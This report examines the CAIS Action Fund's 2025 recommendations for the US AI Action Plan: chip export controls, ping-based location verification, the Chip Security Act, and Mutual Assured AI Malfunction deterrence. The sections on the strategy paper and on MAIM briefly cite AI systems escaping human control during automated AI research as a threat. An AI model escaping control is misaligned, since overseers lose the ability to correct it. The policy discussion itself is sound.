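# The CAIS Action Fund's 2025 recommendations for the US AI Action Plan

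## The request for ideas and the Action Fund's answer

In March 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund), a US advocacy organisation, sent the White House its recommendations for national policy on artificial intelligence. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public what a forthcoming AI Action Plan should include, and the Action Fund's submission was one of more than 10,000 replies. The Action Fund grouped its requests under nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. Under nonproliferation, it asked for tighter control over where advanced AI chips go, including technology to check that exported chips stay where they should. Under deterrence, it asked for better intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities to discourage the most dangerous of them, and more reporting by American developers of frontier AI,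 the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its competitiveness requests covered domestic chip production, immigration for AI talent, and supplies of drones and robots.

### The consultation

The process began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump's science adviser, special adviser for AI and crypto, and national security adviser had 180 days to write a plan for doing so. Three days before signing the order, Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI.

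The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) followed on 6 February. A request for information (RFI) is a notice in which an agency invites public comment before it decides on policy. NITRD, an office that coordinates federal computing research, issued this one on OSTP's behalf. The request listed about twenty possible topics, including chips, national security and export controls. Each organisation could send one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March. Every respondent had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution".

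OSTP published the responses in April; NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) is dated 24 April. NITRD counted 10,068 responses after staff removed duplicates and irrelevant messages. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations, and found that nearly all of the roughly 9,000 individuals who responded were worried about copyright. The 180 days ended on 22 July, and the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan) the next day.

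### The Action Fund

The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. It describes itself as a nonpartisan 501(c)(4) organisation that works to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the country against AI-related security threats. Section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code covers social welfare groups, which may lobby for their cause without limit, whereas charities under section 501(c)(3) can devote only a limited part of their work to lobbying.

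Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress, was the Action Fund's executive director at the time of the submission. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* credits him with a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and publish safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The submission keeps little of SB 1047's approach. The reporting requirement is its only request aimed squarely at model developers, and the others concern chips, spying, factories and visas.

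That emphasis fits the Action Fund's wider agenda. Its undated *Action Fund Policy Priorities* has four headings: chip manufacturing, "compute security" (keeping AI chips in the right hands), malicious use, and global cooperation. Some of the proposals, such as a registry of cutting-edge chips and hardware that makes a chip unusable in an unauthorised country, are more specific than anything in the public summary of the Action Fund's submission to the White House. The Action Fund also wants protection for whistleblowers and American leadership of the international network of AI safety institutes, which the summary does not mention.

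### From a strategy paper to a list of requests

The submission takes its structure from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper published earlier the same month. Dan Hendrycks founded CAIS, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper starts from the prospect of AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it describes three dangers. A rival state could use AI to gain a decisive military advantage, terrorists could use it to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure, and an AI system could escape human control.

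They reject three existing answers before proposing their own. They argue that a hands-off policy would put dangerous capabilities within reach of adversaries. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. A US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be easy to see by satellite, and China would have a strong reason to attack it before it succeeded.

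The last of those objections leads to the paper's central idea, deterrence. A state that races for AI dominance threatens its rivals if it succeeds and everyone if it loses control of its AI. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage its work, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Threats of that kind work poorly on terrorists, so for them the authors propose nonproliferation, which means denying them the tools to do harm. Governments would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and would build safeguards into their public systems. Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They also matter greatly to capability.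 The authors cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Competitiveness, the remaining pillar, includes making AI chips and drones domestically, bringing in AI scientists, writing legal rules for AI agents and managing disruption from automation.

In the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, posted promptly on 6 March, Krovi urged policymakers to put the paper's strategy into action. The RFI closed on 15 March. On 18 March the Action Fund posted a summary of its submission, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. The requests listed below come from that summary, which runs to a few hundred words. The RFI allowed 15 pages, so the submission itself may well contain more.

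| Pillar | Request to the government | Related idea in the strategy paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Robust export controls on AI chips | Treat advanced chips like enriched uranium |
| Nonproliferation | Licensing and notification for export-controlled chips | Sellers name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers; trusted firms may notify instead |
| Nonproliferation | Mandatory location verification for advanced chips | Chips that determine and report where they are |
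| Nonproliferation | Stronger enforcement | More officers, site visits and end-use checks |
| Nonproliferation | Possibly refocusing the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on export control enforcement | AI safety institutes as a channel for sharing threat intelligence with companies |
| Deterrence | More intelligence on foreign frontier AI capabilities | Espionage to detect destabilising projects |
| Deterrence | Offensive cyber capabilities | A larger arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects |
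| Deterrence | Stronger reporting requirements for frontier AI developers | Legal safeguards such as mandatory government testing |
| Competitiveness | Faster growth of domestic AI chip production | Less dependence on Taiwan |
| Competitiveness | Simpler immigration for top AI talent | Easier immigration for AI scientists |
| Competitiveness | Guaranteed drone and robotics supply chains | Domestic drone manufacturing |

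*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper by Hendrycks and his co-authors, puts deterrence first and calls it the paper's principal idea. The Action Fund's list adapts that strategy but leads with nonproliferation, where the government already had an agency and a body of rules to build on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. The list also makes deterrence more one-sided. In the paper, deterrence restrains any state that makes a bid for dominance, including the United States, while the Action Fund writes of America and its allies deterring their "strategic competitors". This more one-sided version is perhaps to be expected in a letter to an administration whose declared policy was AI dominance.

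The bigger loss is in nonproliferation, which the summary limits to chips. It makes no request on the security of model weights or on safeguards against misuse. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because released weights cannot be recalled. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls could work as intended and still do little about a terrorist who downloads a capable model.

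### What kind of document the Action Plan is

The plan's main text is short. IAPP counts 28 pages, while a library record for the White House's *America's AI action plan* (2025) lists 24 numbered pages plus two of front matter. The plan also has three pillars, but different ones: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Each pillar has several objectives, and each objective has a paragraph of explanation followed by recommended actions. There are more than 90 actions in all, and the plan names a lead agency for many of them.

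The AI Action Plan does not have the force of law. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview given after he left OSTP, Dean Ball, who did most of the drafting as a senior policy adviser there, called it a "should" document with no "shalls". He said its actions were meant to be ones that agencies could take now with their existing legal powers and money. OSTP cannot give agencies orders, so Ball was counting on persuasion, visible backing from the president and cabinet, and later pressure from the White House. The three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan do bind federal agencies, but they deal with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and AI exports.

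Some of the Action Fund's requests, such as mandatory location verification or new reporting duties for developers, might need an act of Congress or at least a formal regulation. If the plan's drafters confined themselves to existing powers, they could have agreed with such a request and still left it out or only recommended exploring it.

### Did the submission influence the plan?

Several requests have counterparts in the plan. One recommendation concerns location verification for chips. Another, in the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". The public record doesn't show whether the Action Fund's requests led to these recommendations.

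Others made proposals similar to the Action Fund's. In its own response, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, asked for better export control enforcement, measures to attract AI talent, and a government capacity to evaluate models for national security risks (IFP 2025). Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that Senator Tom Cotton was already using the plan's mention of location verification to promote his Chip Security Act. The plan credits no commenters, and the RFI allowed the government to use responses without attribution, so a phrase in the plan that matches the Action Fund's response could have come from any of these sources.

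IAPP compared the plan with the organisations' comments and found that the White House went further on chip manufacturing and export controls than the commenters generally had. It lists these among the items that seem to come mainly from the administration's own priorities. If relatively few organisations pressed for strict controls, those that did might deserve a larger share of any credit.

Ball's recollections are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the comments played a modest role. He told Statecraft that many were very helpful and a small number were extremely useful. His example was specific advice on electricity for data centres, which helped him learn the subject quickly. He also remembered hearing from dairy farmers, though a section on agriculture did not make it into the plan. But he had done most of his research before he joined the White House, and by late April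 the draft was about 75% similar to the published version. Ball left in August after about four months in the job, so he must have arrived around April, when the comment period was over.

Ideas also reached Ball by other routes. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he describes a flood of unsolicited messages, some from people he had not spoken to since high school. Agencies then reviewed the passages that concerned them, a process Ball likens to 20 or even 40 separate negotiations. An official who had read *Superintelligence Strategy* could have introduced one of its ideas without reading the Action Fund's submission.

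A request that hardly anyone else had made would be better evidence. The most likely candidate on the list is the suggestion about AISI, but the plan differs from that suggestion and gives the institute work on evaluating and testing AI. The Commerce Department had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

Neither the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) nor the CAIS Action Fund publicly claimed victory. The Action Fund's dated list of posts has nothing about the plan in July or August 2025, and the next entry, from September, argues for the Chip Security Act. CAIS responded to the plan in its newsletter but didn't mention the submission. *AI Safety Newsletter #60* praised eight of the plan's policies, including export control enforcement and biosecurity, as "much better than might have been expected".

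They also complained that the plan "forgoes AI nonproliferation", the first pillar of the Action Fund's advice, because the White House aimed to export American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American alliance. They accepted that this might strengthen the US position against China, but feared that dangerous capabilities would spread to malicious actors unless the buyers had strong security. Better export enforcement doesn't fully remove that risk, because a terrorist group could find a way to use a chip that is still in the data centre specified in its export licence.

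## Keeping advanced AI chips from adversaries

The nonproliferation requests assume that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own needs. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund published in September 2025, put the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%. It also said that the Chinese company Huawei could produce only 200,000 AI chips a year, while China's annual demand for the H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. The H20 is made by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. These figures come from an advocacy group and are more than a year old. But as long as China's supply falls short of its demand, a government that decides who may buy Nvidia's chips can influence who builds and runs the most capable AI.

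### Export controls and smuggling

The US government uses export licences to control who can buy advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The seller tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS grants or refuses permission. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

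Buyers in many other countries have faced lighter rules, which smugglers exploit. For example, a trading firm or small data centre operator in Southeast Asia buys servers legally and declares that it will use them locally. It then resells them to a second firm, which ships them to China. After two or three such sales, the manufacturer may not know where its chips are. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) described new Commerce Department restrictions on seven Asian firms and another federal investigation into rerouted chips.

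The Action Fund repeatedly says in its campaign material that an estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. The figure comes from a June 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It is the median of an estimate that runs from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, a range the Action Fund leaves out. At the low end, smuggling would have added little to China's own production, while at the high end it would have supplied more AI chips than Huawei could make in a year.

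Chip smuggling is hard to estimate more precisely because nobody can count smuggled goods directly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said that his agency catches significant smuggling, but he worries that it is "just the tip of the iceberg". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

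### Inspectors and licences

The Action Fund's request for stronger enforcement is the one the Action Plan matches most closely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stations export control officers abroad to visit buyers and check that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The plan recommends that Commerce start a new effort with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers are diverting chips. Commerce could then increase its checks in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no officer.

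The AI Action Plan's enforcement proposals are more detailed than anything in the Action Fund's summary, but they come with no money or staff. The CAIS Action Fund has elsewhere supported a public-private foundation to help the Bureau of Industry and Security with enforcement, and its submission suggested that the AI Safety Institute could also help. The White House adopted neither idea. It did call for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and, if necessary, tariffs to press allies to adopt similar controls, neither of which was on the Action Fund's list.

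The summary calls for a "comprehensive licensing and notification regime" but gives no details. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scheme in which sellers would report each shipment to BIS, in a licence application or, if BIS trusts them, a simple notice. The government could track a chip beyond its first buyer only if every later seller did the same. BIS would then have a record of who should hold each chip, which inspectors could compare with the chips they find on site. But the record would contain only what sellers declare, and a smuggler could lie or stop filing.

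A similar rule already existed when the Action Fund made this request. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. As AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) summarises it, the rule sorted countries into tiers with different restrictions and exceptions, set security and reporting conditions, and let approved companies in most countries receive chips under special programmes. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy*.

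The Action Plan followed two months later, but none of its recommended actions would create a general licensing or notification regime for chips as a replacement. The Action Fund had in effect asked for a wider licensing system while the government was getting rid of one.

### How to locate a chip with a ping

Because inspectors are few and records can be false, the Action Fund also asked for mandatory location verification. Its preferred method times a signal, or "ping", between the chip and a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key in its hardware and sends back. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

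The time that the reply takes then limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives one millisecond after the server sent its query, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. In general:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company has exported chips to a data centre in Singapore, near a trusted server. A chip that answers the server within a millisecond cannot be in China. If someone moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply will take at least 26 milliseconds by cable. Heavy traffic, indirect cable routes and slow processing can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot use delay to make a distant chip look near. A radio link could make it look slightly nearer, since signals travel through air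 at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would take a one-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 150 km. Each server's reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

The Action Fund expects location verification to be accurate to about 50 miles in practice. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for a figure of about 20 miles at best. Either accuracy would easily distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but would not show that a chip had moved to a warehouse across town. If a data centre was close to the Chinese border, there could also be doubt about which side the chip was on.

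The method also shows only where a chip is, not who is using it, so a Chinese company that rents chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia would pass every check. A missing reply does not prove that a chip has been smuggled, because it may be broken, switched off or in a facility with no outside connection. Anyone who managed to extract a chip's secret key could use it in another device near the server to reply in the chip's place. Regulators would still need inspectors to follow up on missing or suspicious replies.

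### "Explore" or "mandatory"

The White House's Action Plan recommends that the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features". The Action Fund had asked for such technology to be mandatory. The recommendation places no duty on chipmakers, and the three bodies could carry it out in full and then decide against using the technology. The White House also has a narrower aim, which is to make sure that chips "are not in countries of concern", whereas the Action Fund wants companies to verify that chips remain in authorised locations. A fairly crude ping could often show that a chip is outside those countries, but confirming that it is still where it is authorised to be may require an inspection.

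The Action Fund's September 2025 paper nevertheless cites the plan as an instruction to explore location verification, and adds that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, had confirmed that the administration was doing so.

At least two research groups besides IFP had similar ideas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) made denying advantages to adversaries one of its three themes. CNAS had been arguing for security features on AI chips since early 2024.

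### The Chip Security Act

The Action Fund wanted Congress to turn "explore" into a requirement. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the Action Plan appeared. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the Action Fund published its case for the bill, a point-by-point defence of it and a formal endorsement, in which it thanked members of both parties.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with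 techniques that are feasible at the time.

The bill would let Commerce choose among chip security mechanisms, which need not be on the chip itself. The options include pings, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's premises, and certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The bill is therefore weaker than the Action Fund's original request for "mandatory location verification technologies", since Commerce could meet the bill's requirements without any technology. The flexibility does have a practical purpose, because some secure data centres have no outside connection and could not respond to a ping.

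Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the bill's audit option calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a dishonest owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the day or hide those that should not be there. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, which is longer than the 2025 version's, though Commerce could act sooner.

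Location reporting would be mainly between companies. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's December 2025 defence of the bill, explains that companies would receive and keep the location data. They would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so the government would not get a live feed of where chips are. This protects customers' privacy, but it lets a company that may not want to lose the customer judge first whether data is suspicious. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

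### The dispute with the chip industry

Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It feared that a mechanism for checking on chips could also be used to attack or disable them. The Action Fund replied that pings would use security features that Nvidia's chips already have, could be added through a software update and would reveal nothing about what a chip is computing. It concluded that they would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That may well be right, but it doesn't fully answer Nvidia's concern, because new software can have flaws too.

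The Action Fund also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That wording would keep the government from using the law to demand a kill switch, though it wouldn't stop a chipmaker from adding one.

The Action Fund's undated list of policy priorities supports geofencing, which means making chips stop working in unauthorised countries. Yet in its December 2025 defence, the Action Fund says it doesn't want kill switches, backdoors or spyware. The list may reflect an older position, but a sceptical chipmaker could still take it as a sign that location checks are only the first step.

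In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups had earlier wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund called this a catch-22, since nobody could validate the technology at that scale without deploying it. It also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

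The objection has since become much weaker. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

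Nvidia's actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool against smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software judges location partly by measuring signal delays, as a ping does, and covers more than 100,000 chips. The tool is therefore well beyond a prototype, but its use so far does not show how the method performs against an owner who is trying to cheat, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

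Trade groups also warned that foreign customers would lose trust in American chips and buy elsewhere. The Action Fund argued instead that verification would let the government safely approve more exports. Without it, the Fund said, the government must either block sales to whole regions, which pushes buyers towards Chinese suppliers, or allow sales and accept the smuggling. Three security companies made a similar commercial case to Congress in June 2026, although they develop location technology and would profit from the bill. The Action Fund's argument assumes that officials are holding back exports for fear of diversion, but over the same period they were opening the Chinese market itself to American chips.

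### Legal sales to China

Location verification has no bearing on chips that Nvidia sells to China under licence, because those chips are where they should be. In 2025 the Trump administration licensed two American companies to sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. On 13 January 2026 BIS went further and eased its licensing policy for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. It now considers those sales case by case, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Nash reports that official documents show approvals for very large sales to Chinese companies.

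These permissions alone do not show how many chips arrived. According to Faisal, by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. The administration still supports the policy. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

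Many in Congress disagree, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for over half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and would target Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, which a ping cannot detect. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

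The package gained momentum in November after reports that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. In *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that this made new legislation more likely. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. This was the last approval the package needed from its negotiators, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied to remove a similar chip measure from the previous defence bill.

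## Deterring and outcompeting rival states

Export controls can slow a rival's AI work but do little about a government that already has large data centres. For that case, the CAIS Action Fund wants the United States to watch foreign AI projects more closely and to have offensive cyber capabilities that would "credibly deter rivals from high-risk AI development programs". Both recommendations are based on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* describes as a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

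### The argument for MAIM

A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure those rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia doubting American assurances. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Each generation would build the next, so a lead of a few months could grow until rivals could never catch up. Humans could also lose control more easily, because they would supervise very little of the work.

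Rivals would therefore have a motive for sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they also have the means. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

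The attacks form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the milder attacks gives the other side a chance to back down.

Despite its name's similarity to Mutual Assured Destruction, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

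A government can't make such a threat without knowing what its rivals are building, which is why the recommendations include a request for intelligence. Offensive cyber capabilities would give it an option short of a missile strike. But cyber weapons are awkward deterrents. They often depend on flaws that the target would fix if it knew about them, so a government that reveals enough to make its threat believable may lose the weapon.

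### Knowing when to act

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in the magazine AI Frontiers, describes two ways intelligence gathering could fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence, or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a new algorithm that makes the chips far more productive. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

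Better spying would reduce both errors, but Arnold points out that the access that lets a spy judge a rival's progress also lets the spy steal the rival's methods. The rival would probably respond with more secrecy and disinformation.

Even a well-informed government would have to decide which development justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, and a rival could keep advancing without any one step seeming worth a war.

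Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, objects that this is too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that there is no sharp boundary between ordinary software development by AI and automated AI research, so a state could cross the line quickly and with little outward sign. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but a line this early would require the world to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, at least for a time.

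Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a vague red line can still deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would prompt a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a company could automate its research in secret.

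Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with espionage and develop into agreed verification. That is plausible, but governments would then start relying on MAIM when they know least about each other's projects.

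### Would the threat work?

The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that states would act even if they saw the danger. For MAIM to restrain anyone, each government must believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, will attack to prevent it, and will either succeed or start a total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is a much vaguer threat than a bomb, so leaders would find it easier to ignore.

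Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games described in MIRI's essay, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

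A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why delay may not deter. Suppose a government values AI dominance at 100 and puts the cost of a failed project at 10. If sabotage has a probability *p* of stopping the project for good, the expected value of racing is:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*

This is positive until *p* reaches about 0.91, so sabotage would need a more than 90% chance of success to deter the government. Suppose the government also believes there is a 50% chance that a finished superintelligence would escape control, causing a loss of 100. Completing the project is then worth nothing on average, so even a small risk of sabotage makes racing worse than not racing. MAIM therefore works best on governments that already fear losing control of the superintelligence they are building.

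Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. They see MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. By that standard, even a delay of a few months has some value, though each further delay would require another attack on a target that is now alert.

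The attacks could themselves start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. An American president considering an attack on Chinese data centres would face a similar choice.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, takes the objection further. Within days of the strategy's release, he and his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller had responded with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also recalls the earlier commentary's warning of "a hair-trigger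 balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a danger that neither can define.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to attack a rival close to superintelligence even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed rules would make their response less chaotic. This is a good reply if one state could leap ahead, but Mazarr doubts that it could. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, with years between some discoveries and their practical use. No single moment would then justify a preventive attack.

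He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, gather more intelligence, and protect its infrastructure so well that an attack would gain little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

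The Action Fund's requests for intelligence on Chinese AI and for offensive cyber capabilities can be accepted or rejected separately. Mazarr, who rejects MAIM, also wants as much of this intelligence as possible. The case for offensive cyber capabilities depends much more than the case for intelligence on whether threats of sabotage would calm a crisis or make it worse.

### Intelligence without sabotage in the Action Plan

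The Action Plan makes the same division. It recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP monitor foreign frontier AI projects. In AGORA's copy, this recommendation appears under the heading on AI adoption, next to a recommendation to compare how quickly rival militaries are adopting AI. Oliver Guest, a researcher at IAPS, called the monitoring "critical" because so many policymakers had missed DeepSeek's rise, although some open sources had pointed to the company months earlier.

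The *AI Action Plan* never proposes to deter or sabotage a foreign AI project, and none of the seven headings in its international pillar concerns doing so. The plan notes that AI will become more useful for both cyber offence and defence, but the actions that follow are about defending American infrastructure. A separate budget law, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations under Indo-Pacific Command, the military command responsible for the region around China. It did not earmark the money for AI targets.

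The plan's recommendation that the government write standards for military and intelligence data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" conflicts with MAIM. Under MAIM, stability depends partly on rivals knowing they could disable each other's projects, and its proponents warn against protecting AI development in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. On this point the plan is closer to Mazarr. A government that wants AI dominance has little reason to leave its own projects open to attack.

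### Making AI chips in the United States

The recommendations on competitiveness start with domestic chip production. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. An invasion or blockade could cut off the American supply. Export controls would then be of little use, because they preserve an advantage only while the United States can get chips itself.

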